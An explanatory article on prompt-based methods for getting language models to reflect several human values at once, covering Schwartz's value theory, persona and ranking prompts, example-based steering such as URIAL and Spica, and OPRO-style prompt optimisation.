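# Prompt-based methods for representing multiple human values in language models

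## What it means to give a language model several values through its prompt

A prompt is all the text a large language model receives before it starts to write a response. People can use it to ask for values as well as information. A value here is a broad goal or standard, stated in words, that a response should reflect, such as security or fairness. A value set is a list of values that one response should reflect together. Asking for one value is fairly easy, but asking for several is harder because they may conflict and the model has to reflect them all in a single response.

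A user might write that their family expects them to take over the bakery it has run for three generations, that a start-up in another city has offered them a job that may not exist in a year, and that they do not know what to do. The value set in this example is tradition, meaning respect for the customs of one's family, culture or religion, and stimulation, meaning novelty, excitement and challenge.

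A model prompted with tradition alone might answer that the user holds three generations of work in trust and should settle the bakery's future with their parents before replying to the start-up. A model prompted with stimulation alone might present the uncertainty as a reason to go, because the user will learn more in a risky year than in ten predictable ones. A model prompted with both might suggest taking the job for one year, agreeing on a return date with the family first, and coming home to work the holiday season. Or it might suggest staying and using the bakery to try something nobody in the family has tried. Both values shape the advice in either case. If an answer praises the family's heritage but then simply tells the user to leave, only stimulation has shaped the advice.

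Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

### Steering a model without opening it

Chat systems usually place a block of text, the system prompt, before the user's message. A developer can use it to give the model a meta-instruction, a general instruction about which values to reflect in every response. It can be as short as "Embody Security and Conformity in your response," an example from *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for improving such instructions automatically. A developer can also add demonstrations, which are example queries with answers for the model to imitate. In-context alignment means using either or both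 of these techniques without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

Given a query *x*, a language model draws its response *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y*|*x*). Adding a meta-instruction *e* before the query changes the distribution to *p*ₑ(*y*|*x*). The developer can choose only *e*, so any change in behaviour has to come from abilities and associations that the model already has.

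One reason to use only prompts is that they take less work than fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning needs data that show what a good response looks like for each set of values, and ten values alone yield 45 pairs and 210 sets of four. Collecting examples and training a model for each set would be a large undertaking, whereas a new prompt takes minutes to write.

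Prompting also works without access to a model's internals. Many developers use a black-box model, which they can query for outputs but whose weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while writing) they cannot see or change. Some methods steer a response by editing those activations or by adjusting the probability of each next word. Jiang and colleagues note that these methods offer finer control, but the methods require access that a black-box model does not provide.

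People also differ in their values. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this the main argument for prompts, because values fixed in the weights become a problem when behaviour has to adapt to the people in the conversation, their preferences and the social norms around them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh show how a prompt can be adapted to one person. They gave 959 people in the United States a 57-item questionnaire and used the answers to compute how much each person cares about each of 19 values, relative to that person's own average. For each query, a language model then rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each value's score is its importance multiplied by its relevance, and the two values with the highest scores go into the prompt.

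Suppose the bakery user scores 1.0 on security, 0.8 on tradition and 0.6 on stimulation, and the labels are 0.5 for security and 1 for the other two. Multiplying each score by its label gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Tradition and stimulation go into the prompt, but security stays out, although it matters most to this user in general. The value set can therefore change with every user and every question. It would be hard to match this by training a separate model for each set.

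The case for prompts rests on their low resource needs, accessibility and flexibility, not on evidence that they are the strongest tool. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ranks ways of shifting a model's values by the resources they require and places prompting near the bottom, but it also identifies values that are hard to change by prompting and need changes to the weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh got their best results by combining value prompts with small trained add-ons to the model.

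### Schwartz's ten values

Tradition and stimulation come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which supplies many of the value sets in this literature. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: individuals' biological needs, coordinated social interaction, and the survival of groups.

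| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and choice; creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence that society recognises | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
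| Security | Safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

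The order of the rows matters because the ten values form a circle, with universalism at the bottom sitting next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and the further apart two values are on the circle, the more their motives conflict. Seeking power and seeking achievement support each other. Achievement and benevolence tend to conflict because pursuing one's own success leaves less time for others who need help. Schwartz also uses the pair from the bakery example, noting that chasing novelty is likely to undermine time-honoured customs.

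The circle can be summarized by two broad oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Tradition and conformity share one wedge because both involve subordinating oneself to outside expectations. Conformity means deferring to people such as parents, teachers and bosses, who may change their minds, while tradition means deferring to customs fixed in the past. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) puts tradition on the outer edge of the wedge because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side of the circle.

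Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People rank the values very differently, but their rankings appear to follow the same compatibilities and oppositions. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values, the version that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use.

Schwartz writes that people do pursue competing values, "but not in a single act"; they do so through different acts, at different times and in different settings. If a response counts as a single act, it seems nearly impossible for it to reflect two opposed values, but a response that gives advice can describe many acts. The suggestion of a year away, an agreed return and holidays at the bakery works because it gives each value its own time and place. This approach is much easier to use when a user asks for a plan than when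 they ask for a verdict, such as whether a particular law is just.

Reflecting every value in a prompt also gets harder as the list grows. Jiang and colleagues judge it "implausible" that one response could embody all ten values, so they build two sets of four. One represents Confucianism (benevolence, conformity, tradition and security) and the other modern liberalism (universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation). Both representations are rough, and Jiang and colleagues concede that tying liberalism to hedonism may oversimplify. The sets' positions on Schwartz's circle matter more for testing. The values in each set are adjacent, so on Schwartz's theory they should mostly support one another, and a conflict is unlikely to explain why a model leaves one out. Jiang and colleagues call the failure to reflect all the values in a prompt, even compatible ones, the instruction bottleneck.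 The bakery query adds the problem of value conflict, because its two values come from opposite sides of the circle.

### Helpful and harmless values

Developers want almost any assistant to help the user and do no harm, and these two demands are the other common source of value sets. Jiang and colleagues divide each demand into four values.

The helpful values are coherence (a clear and consistent structure), complexity (how much expertise the content reflects), verbosity (how much detail it includes) and helpfulness itself (whether the response does what the user was really asking for). Each harmless value addresses a type of risk from a taxonomy that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. Non-toxicity rules out insults, threats and demeaning language, and fairness rules out stereotypes and unjust treatment of marginalised groups. Information safety protects private or sensitive information,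 and the responsible uses value discourages help with fraud, disinformation or malicious code.

Verbosity counts as a value only under the broad definition above, which covers any standard for a response. Next to universalism, it looks like a formatting preference. A deeper difference between the two families is that Schwartz's values describe what motivates people, while the helpful and harmless values are norms that a developer normally wants every response to meet, whoever is asking. None of Schwartz's values is good or bad in itself, and a user who cares little for stimulation is not making a mistake, so the choice of set is itself something to personalise. The helpful and harmless set usually stays fixed, and the difficulty is in meeting all of it.

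No circular arrangement predicts which of these values will conflict. Whether they do depends mostly on the query. The eight values don't conflict when a user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis, but helpfulness conflicts with responsible uses when a user asks for a convincing phishing email. A model can often serve both values to some extent by explaining why it will not write the email and how to recognise one.

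### Three aims that share a name

Pluralistic alignment is work on models that serve people with differing values. The term covers aims that are easy to confuse, and most later work separates them the way Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) do in *Position*.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, which it can do in one response by synthesising them. For the bakery query, it would present the cases for staying and for leaving, along with options that have little to do with tradition or stimulation, such as selling the business or holding out for a safer offer.

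Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully reflect a specified perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. For example, a model told to reflect tradition gives advice that follows from tradition and does not have to include other reasonable views.

A model has distributional pluralism, relative to some population, if it gives each answer as often as that population would. If 60% of the population would tell the user to stay, about 60% of the model's answers should say so. This property can only be assessed across many responses.

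Each aim can fail in a different way. Covering a range of views can create false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Steering a model toward a perspective can reduce that perspective to a stereotype. Matching a population's opinions reproduces the harmful ones too, and someone has to decide which population a general-purpose model should match.

Reflecting several specified values in one response is a form of steering. Sorensen and colleagues explicitly allow a model to be steered to a set of attributes as well as to a single one. The task also resembles Overton pluralism, because the response has to cover several things and fails if it leaves one out. An Overton response must cover every reasonable view, and it may report them side by side without endorsing any. A response steered to tradition and stimulation needs to cover only those two values, but it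 has to act on both. "Some people would stay and others would go" might be the start of a decent Overton answer, but it is a weak attempt to reflect the two values because neither has shaped any advice.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a model can change its answer when the prompt changes without faithfully representing the perspective in the prompt. They also ask whose preferences define success, which is a difficult question for value prompts. Tests of whether a response reflects tradition, for example, usually compare it with a short definition of tradition. A response could match that definition even if people who live by tradition would not recognise their own outlook in it.

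The usual measure is the conformity score, which is unrelated to Schwartz's value of conformity. A rater, usually another language model, scores how strongly a response reflects each value, typically from 1 to 5, and the conformity score is the average of these ratings. A bakery answer that scores 5 on tradition and 1 on stimulation therefore gets the same 3 as an answer that scores 3 on both.

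## Ways of stating values in a prompt

The simplest way to ask for several values is to list their names. For the bakery query, the whole meta-instruction could be:

> Reflect tradition and stimulation in your response.

Longer prompts may define the values, ask the model to think about them before answering, describe a person who holds them, rank them by priority, or give an example of a good answer. Each addition makes the prompt more specific, but whether it improves the response depends a lot on the model and on how researchers measure the result.

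### Names and definitions

In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme tested prompts that name a value without explaining it, one value at a time. They had a model write the next turn in each of 1,000 conversations from a dialogue dataset. They used Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, a variant of an open chat model without the usual moral guardrails, which might have interfered with the steering. The baseline command was "Generate a short response." In the value prompt, the command was to generate a short response that aligns with a named value, and the system message also stated that responses are based on a specific value.

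A classifier trained to detect Schwartz's values then checked for the named value twice, first in the last two turns of the original dialogue and then in the last turn plus the model's response. A response can gain a value that the dialogue lacked (*G*), retain one that it had (*R*), lose one (*L*) or leave the value absent (*N*). The score for a value is

*S* = *G* + *R* − *L* − 0.5*N*.

Abbo and Belpaeme penalize an absent value less than a lost one because some values are irrelevant to a short exchange. They then rescale *S* so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1.

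For example, the classifier found self-direction in 310 of the 1,000 dialogues. With the value prompt, the model retained it in 292 of them, lost it in 18, gained it in 550 others and left it absent in 140, so *S* = 550 + 292 − 18 − 70 = 754. The worst possible score, from losing all 310 and gaining none of the other 690, is −655. The best is 1,000. The rescaled score is therefore (754 + 655) / (1,000 + 655), or 0.85.

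| Value | Baseline prompt | Value named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.85 | +0.46 |
| Achievement | 0.57 | 0.93 | +0.37 |
| Hedonism | 0.50 | 0.86 | +0.36 |
| Security | 0.55 | 0.88 | +0.33 |
| Tradition | 0.54 | 0.83 | +0.29 |
| Power | 0.64 | 0.87 | +0.22 |
| Benevolence | 0.61 | 0.80 | +0.19 |
| Stimulation | 0.69 | 0.83 | +0.14 |
| Universalism | 0.81 | 0.93 | +0.12 |
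| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.54 | +0.10 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.83 | |

Every value rose, but conformity rose least and stayed absent in 438 dialogues. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest this may be because it is abstract or depends on the social context. Universalism rose second least by their figures, although they list it among the values that benefited most. It started at 0.81, so it had little room to improve.

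The classifier is a weakness of the study. It reached an F1 score of 0.66 on labelled test data (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) and labelled only 51% of the security examples correctly. The scoring also does not distinguish responses that oppose a value from responses that ignore it. Abbo and Belpaeme did not measure how naming one value affected the scores for the other nine, so a prompt could have raised all ten scores simply by making the model more inclined to talk about values in general.

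*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) does control for this, in an experiment that added the name of a value to each question in a shorter version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Names of unrelated values changed the answers more than the name of the value that the question measures. Steering would have produced the opposite, so the paper concludes that the models were not steerable to these values. Both results can be right, since a name may reliably bring a value into free text without moving questionnaire ratings in the matching direction. But the second result makes it harder to attribute the whole rise from 0.57 to 0.83 to the particular names.

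One possible reason for such failures is that a name can mean several things. "Security" might suggest a family's savings, national defence or strong passwords. A definition narrows this down:

> Reflect both of these values in your response. Tradition: commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion. Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge in life.

The wording for stimulation follows *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing what models prioritise. A definition can also add content that the name does not suggest. Jiang and colleagues define universalism as "a belief in equal respect, empathy, and protection for all humans and nature", and few people would guess from the name that it includes nature. The helpful values probably need definitions even more. A model asked for "complexity"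 might write convoluted sentences when the developer wants content that reflects expertise.

If the judge model scores responses against the same definition of a value that the prompt gives, a response can appear to reflect the value by repeating the definition's wording, even if its advice would have been the same without the definition.

### Reasoning about the values first

A developer can ask the model to work out how the values apply before it answers:

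> Before you answer, work out what tradition and stimulation each recommend in this situation. Then write a response that reflects both.

Language models generate text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A sentence about what valuing tradition would mean for a third-generation bakery therefore gives the model something concrete to build on in the rest of the response, unlike the word "tradition" alone.

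*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) includes a prompt of this kind for a narrower task, choosing between two ready-made responses. The system prompt names an attribute, such as care, and states how strongly the chosen response should show it. The model gives a one-sentence reason before choosing. In the worked example, someone asks whether to threaten to leave their husband unless he makes friends, and the chosen response recommends a serious conversation. The reason given, that it is good to talk to a spouse about problems, turns an abstract value into a rule of thumb that fits the case.

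Asking a model to reason doesn't reliably help with whole value sets, though. Adding this request to a plain instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's conformity scores on all five sets that Jiang and colleagues tested, mostly by small amounts. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and the plain instruction worked much better with o4-mini, which is trained to reason before it answers, so newer models may not need to be asked to reason.

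### Personas and moral profiles

A persona prompt describes someone who holds the values and asks the model to answer as that person:

> Answer as someone who keeps the customs of their family and community and who also looks for novelty and challenge.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested a prompt that states one value, which they call a value anchor. They gave six models the 57-item questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 narrower values and added "Answer as a person that is", followed by a description such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution." The descriptions came from a different questionnaire, so the models could not match identical wording. The comparison prompts gave the questionnaire's instructions alone, a title and surname, a persona the model had written, or an age, gender, occupation and hobby. Each model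 answered each kind of prompt 300 times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

Rozen and colleagues tested whether the values in the models' answers were related to one another as they are in people's answers. For each prompt, they calculated the correlations among the 19 values across the 300 runs and mapped the values so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. They compared this map with one built from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, in which the values form Schwartz's circle. They scored each prompt by the sum of squared differences between the two maps, so lower is better. For Gemini Pro at temperature 0, the value anchor scored 0.11, the self-written persona 0.39, the demographic details 0.42, the names 0.71 and the plain questionnaire 0.87. The value anchor came first or tied for first in 11 of the 12 combinations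 of model and temperature.

An anchor affects the scores of more than one value. The anchored value scores highest, its neighbours on the circle also score high, and values on the far side score low. Averaged over all anchors, the scores roughly follow a sine wave around the circle. Only one model, Gemma 2 9B, departs much from this pattern.

This also matters for value sets, although Rozen and colleagues anchored only one value at a time. In the Confucian set, where the values are neighbours, each description should lend some support to the others. In the bakery set, describing someone who loves novelty should lower tradition, and describing someone who keeps customs should lower stimulation. Giving a persona both traits therefore requires a combination that goes against the pattern.

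Questionnaire ratings also differ greatly from advice. The models in this experiment returned numbers and were told not to explain them, so the results show that a persona can change how a model describes itself. *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined whether a persona also aligns a model's choices with its stated values.

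Lekkerkerker's personas come from moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgement through six concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each profile marks every foundation HIGH or LOW, which gives 2⁶ = 64 profiles. The prompt also lists up to ten words for each foundation, such as "peace" and "justice" for what upholds it and "betray" for what violates it. Lekkerkerker used labels instead of numbers because small models handle numerical magnitudes poorly. In the same style, a Schwartz profile for the bakery user might be "Tradition: HIGH. Stimulation: HIGH. Security: LOW."

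The test set has 616 scenarios, one for each combination of 56 specific Schwartz values, such as social justice or politeness, and 11 topics, such as work, religion and health. In one task, the model rates its agreement with the value in that context on a six-point scale. In another, it chooses among six actions ranging from strongly in line with the value to strongly against it. A contradiction occurs when the model agrees with the value but chooses an action against it, or the reverse. The distance is the gap in points between the two answers. Lekkerkerker ran each task three times with the options in a different order and normally took the majority answer.

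| Model | Contradictions without a profile | Profiles that reduced contradictions | Profiles that reduced the average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 199 of 616 | 13 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 62 of 616 | 16 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 480 of 616 | 45 of 64 | 39 of 64 |

No profile closed the gap between stated values and chosen actions for all three models. For Llama, most profiles reduced the average distance between the two, but few made it contradict itself less often. All 16 profiles that reduced Gemma's contradictions set care to HIGH, and the only one that reduced its average distance set every other value to LOW. Qwen seems to respond best, but it also had the most contradictions to remove. In nearly all of them, it disagreed with a value and then chose an action that served it.

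Lekkerkerker's F1 scores rank the models differently because they count only shared disagreement as a success. Qwen gets the highest F1 score despite contradicting itself in most scenarios, and Gemma gets the lowest, largely because it rarely disagrees. Contradiction counts are easier to interpret.

Profiles did affect answers systematically. In one pattern Lekkerkerker describes, answers about equality changed to disagreement only when care and fairness were both LOW, and a HIGH for care guaranteed agreement. But Qwen's reasoning sometimes identified its assigned profile correctly and was then followed by the same disagreeing answer as before. This is also a problem for reasoning-first prompts, since a correct account of the values may not affect the answer.

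Two features of the experiment limit what this failure shows. The models have 1 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The experiment measures whether a model's two answers match each other, not whether they match the profile, so a profile that changed both answers exactly as requested could leave the gap between them as wide as before. Still, Jiang and colleagues also found that two persona prompts did worse than the bare query on both Schwartz sets with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

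A persona can also name only a social group and leave the values implicit. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) measures how often a model's top answer matches the most common answer in each of 13 demographic groups. Across four base models, prompting raised the average match from 37.5% to 39.9% in one and from 38.0% to 40.9% in another, lowered it from 42.1% to 41.2% in a third, and left the fourth unchanged. The better of two fine-tuning methods raised the average match to between 45.0% and 48.0% in all four. If a developer knows which values matter, describing them is probably safer than relying on a demographic label to imply them.

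### Ranking the values

None of the prompts so far settles what to do when the values conflict. A ranking does:

> Reflect tradition and stimulation in your response. Where they conflict, tradition comes first.

Even a prompt that ranks tradition above stimulation is ambiguous. It could mean that stimulation counts only once tradition is fully satisfied, in which case the user should probably stay at the bakery and try new recipes. Or it could mean that tradition weighs more, which would allow a year away with a firm return date. A developer who cares about the difference has to state which meaning is intended. Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoid the problem by using their ranking only to choose which values go into the prompt.

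To test whether a ranking works, researchers first need to know which values the model favours without it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, reports that the models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and to oppose power and achievement. A prompt that ranks benevolence above power may therefore seem to work when it only matches the model's default.

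*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* offers a suitable design for measuring priorities. Its framework builds scenarios that force a trade-off between opposed values from Schwartz's theory, varies the context, and uses a judge model to score the responses. A test of rankings could run every scenario twice, once with each value ranked first. If the prompt controls the priority, the response should favor the other value when the ranking is reversed. The conformity score is unsuitable for this test because a plain average can score a response that follows the ranking lower than one that ignores it.

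### Showing examples

A prompt can also include a demonstration:

> Reflect tradition and stimulation, as in this example. Someone's parents want a church wedding, but the couple would rather marry on a glacier. A good answer would be "Hold the ceremony in your parents' church, with the rites your families know, and then cross the glacier together on your honeymoon."

The answer accommodates both values, as the year away did for the bakery. The model may copy the wrong feature and recommend a trip to everyone.

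Later work on value prompts takes much of its demonstration format from URIAL, a method for base models introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Developers normally fine-tune it into an assistant. To measure how much this training changes, Lin and colleagues took responses from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model and checked how its base version ranked each token (a word or part of a word). The base model ranked the fine-tuned model's token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The biggest differences were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which set the style of a response or begin a refusal.

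If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model a style, a few examples of that style in the prompt might have much of the same effect. The URIAL prompt starts with a general description of a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example queries with carefully written answers. The answers engage with the question, list detailed points where that makes sense and end with a short summary. One example responds to someone who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. The answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ways to deal with the theft, rather than only refusing. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every query.

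Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions and had OpenAI models rate the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The base Llama 2 7B model averaged 2.90 with only a template, 3.18 with plain examples and 3.72 with examples retrieved for each query from a collection of 800,000. URIAL raised the average to 4.33, close to the fine-tuned chat version's 4.47. With Mistral 7B, a stronger base model, URIAL scored 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the fine-tuned version.

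The choice of examples also affects the balance between values. Lin and colleagues kept the same list of values in the system prompt but went from three examples to eight, including one more about safety. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its scores on the other five measures all fell slightly, with helpfulness going from 4.22 to 4.08.

The quality of the examples seems to matter more than which ones are used. Mistral's average was almost the same, 4.64, with a different set of three. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that random sets of three examples from a carefully curated dataset did as well as URIAL's or better. For value sets, Jiang and colleagues got lower scores with demonstrations written by a language model than with handwritten ones.

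URIAL mainly made base models behave like assistants, which chat models already do, so its success doesn't show that three examples can teach a set of values. Demonstrations for tradition and stimulation have to convey how to weigh the two, and a consistent format may not help with that.

### Choosing examples by what a group prefers

Lin and colleagues used the same examples for everyone, while *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) chooses different examples for different groups. Methods that retrieve examples usually select those whose queries are similar to the user's. *Spica* also considers whether the group has a clear preference about how a model should respond to each query.

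The first step is to build a bank of scenarios, each containing a query, several possible responses and people's ratings of them. Chen and colleagues took queries from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, and kept those from sessions that steered participants towards values or controversial subjects. They then generated five types of response: a polite refusal, a brief factual answer, a detailed factual answer, an answer that covers several value perspectives, and an answer that takes a position. New responses were important because existing models might never produce the kind of answer some groups prefer.

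The participants were 544 people in the United States from four groups, defined by party (Republican or Democrat) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. Each participant saw 15 queries with five responses apiece and rated each response and the general strategy behind it from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate).

Spica then calculates two numbers for each scenario and group. Stability measures how much the group's members agree. It is the variance of their ratings for each of the five response types, averaged over the types and negated so that more agreement gives a higher number. Contrast measures how much members care which response they get, and is the variance of each member's ratings across the five types, averaged over the members.

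Three cases show why Spica uses both stability and contrast. If everyone in a group rates a refusal 1 and a detailed answer 5, stability and contrast are both high, and the scenario is a good example of what the group wants. If half the members reverse those ratings, contrast stays high but stability falls, because the group has no shared preference. If everyone rates everything 3, stability is perfect but contrast is zero, and the example doesn't show which response the group prefers.

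For a new query *x* and a stored scenario *x′*, Spica combines these numbers with ordinary similarity:

*d̄*(*x*, *x′*) = *w*₁ · similarity + *w*₂ · stability + *w*₃ · contrast + *c*.

The weights *w* and the constant *c* come from a linear regression for each group. It predicts the Euclidean distance between the group's ratings of each response type for the two queries. A low *d̄* predicts that the group wants the same kind of response to both, so Spica retrieves the scenarios with the lowest *d̄*. In some of the regressions for non-religious groups, greater similarity predicted a worse match between ratings.

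The last step is to put the retrieved scenarios into the prompt, after a standard instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. Chen and colleagues compared four formats. The prompt showed either the best-rated option alone or the best and worst together, with labels for how appropriate each one was, and the options were either full responses or short descriptions of a strategy. With GPT-4o, showing the best and worst full responses together worked best, and the outputs scored 0.10 points higher on the five-point scale than those generated without examples. None of the formats reliably helped the smaller Llama 3 8B.

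For the final test, Chen and colleagues recruited 120 new participants and used 75 new queries. These are the results for GPT-4o, as changes from the ratings for responses without any examples:

| Group | Examples chosen by similarity alone | Spica with contrasting responses |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat, religious | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Democrat, non-religious | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Republican, religious | −0.07 | +0.09 |
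| Republican, non-religious | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Similarity-based examples made the responses worse for both Republican groups, even though the preferred answers in those examples came from their own members. With Spica, all four groups preferred the steered responses, but non-religious Democrats gained less than before. Across all groups, no method was significantly better than another. The gain of 0.16 points for non-religious Republicans was significant (*p* = 0.044), and the equal gain for religious Republicans narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). These effects are small, and the sample was only about 80 people across the four groups, because Chen and colleagues set a third of the participants aside for a separate comparison.

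In a separate comparison that pooled everyone into one group, Spica's extra measures brought no benefit, probably because such a mixed group has few consistent preferences.

### Inferring preferences or naming values

Spica does not require anyone to name a group's values. This is useful when groups name the same values but prioritize them differently. For example, two groups may both want answers to be correct and respectful, but one may prefer a blunt correction and the other a gentle one. Their ratings would reflect this difference, even though a list of values would be the same for both. A ranking of the values could also express it, but someone would have to know the order in advance and state it correctly for every kind of query.

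Named values are much easier to inspect and change than rated examples. A user can read "tradition and stimulation" and object that stimulation does not matter to them. But if a group's ratings favour refusing a certain kind of question, the reason could be caution, respect for authority or distrust of AI, and the ratings do not show which. Spica's five types of response also differ mainly in how directly and fully they answer, so the ratings may show whether a group wants the model to take a position on the bakery, but not whether that position should favour tradition.

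A group's average rating may also fit some members badly, and ratings take more work to collect because each new group needs new participants. *ValuesRAG* reduces this work by taking cultural and demographic information for the prompt from the World Values Survey, an existing international survey. However, the survey answers concern people's values in general, whereas Spica's participants rated how a model should respond to particular queries.

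## Searching for a better prompt when only the outputs can be seen

After a developer chooses a value set, someone still has to word the prompt, and it is hard to tell how well a prompt will work by reading it. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested short instructions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 71.8% of them with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." It solved only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two.

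If wording can matter this much, it makes sense to try many prompts and measure the results. Formally, the developer wants the text *e*\* with the highest expected score:

*e*\* = arg maxₑ E[*s*(*x*, *y*)], with *x* ~ *D* and *y* ~ *p*ₑ(*y*|*x*).

*D* is the range of queries that users are likely to send, *p*ₑ(*y*|*x*) is again the model's response distribution with *e* in the prompt, and *s* scores how well a response reflects the values. Developers can't compute this expectation exactly, so they average the score over a sample of queries.

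A black-box model returns only text, so the developer has to propose a prompt, look at its score and propose another. Each trial costs money because the target model has to answer every sample query and a judge model has to rate every answer. With access to the weights, the developer could instead calculate how small changes to the input would change the score and use that gradient to improve the prompt.

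### How OPRO searches

Yang and colleagues automate this loop with a method called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). Each step starts with a list of the 20 best instructions so far and their scores, in ascending order. OPRO gives an optimiser model this list and three sample problems, and asks for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. It makes this request eight times. The target model then answers the training problems with each new instruction, and the instruction's score is the share of correct answers. The new instructions join the list, and the loop repeats for up to 200 steps.

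For values, a judge's ratings would replace the share of correct answers. With invented scores, the request for the bakery values might read:

> Here are some earlier instructions and their scores, lowest first.
>
> "Reflect tradition and stimulation in your response." Score: 5.1
>
> "Suggest something new that the user's family would recognise as its own." Score: 6.8
>
> The instruction will go before queries such as "My family expects me to take over the bakery."
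>
> Write a new instruction that differs from these and scores as high as possible.

On GSM8K, OPRO started from "Let's solve the problem," which scored 60.5% on the training problems. By the sixth step, after fewer than 50 new instructions, it had reached 78.2% with "Let's do the math!" The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," took 107 steps to find and scored 80.2% on the test problems.

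The search seems to depend largely on the record of past scores. When Yang and colleagues gave the model only the starting instruction and its score and asked for 50 GSM8K instructions at once, none beat the starting instruction. Hiding the scores or listing the best instructions first also made the search less effective.

A score doesn't indicate what went wrong, though. Yang and colleagues tried showing the optimiser model problems that earlier instructions had failed on, but this made little difference. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026), which treats OPRO as the representative method of its kind, distinguishes two causes of failure. The optimiser model may fail to capture the structure of the problem, or make errors while searching.

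### Scoring several values at once

OPRO ranks instructions by a single number, but a value set produces several. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, describe each prompt by a vector of expected scores, one for each of *m* objectives:

*μ*(*e*) = (*μ*₁(*e*), …, *μ*ₘ(*e*)).

Suppose three candidate prompts for the bakery values get these average ratings:

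| Prompt | Tradition | Stimulation | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

A has the highest sum, so it has the highest conformity score. B has the highest minimum. A Pareto front removes the need to choose between them, because it keeps every prompt that no other prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. A and B each score higher than the other on one value, so both stay on the front. Both dominate C, so C is removed.

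A sum can hide a neglected value because gains on other values make up for the loss. The problem gets worse as the number of values grows. With eight values, a new prompt could lower fairness from 5 to 1 and still have a higher sum if the other seven each gained 0.6. An optimiser model that receives only the total has no information about the drop in fairness, and it may base its next proposals on that prompt. Jiang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of the value scores, which penalises very low scores more heavily. On the raw ratings above, this would still put A ahead of B, since 5 × 2 is more than 3 × 3.

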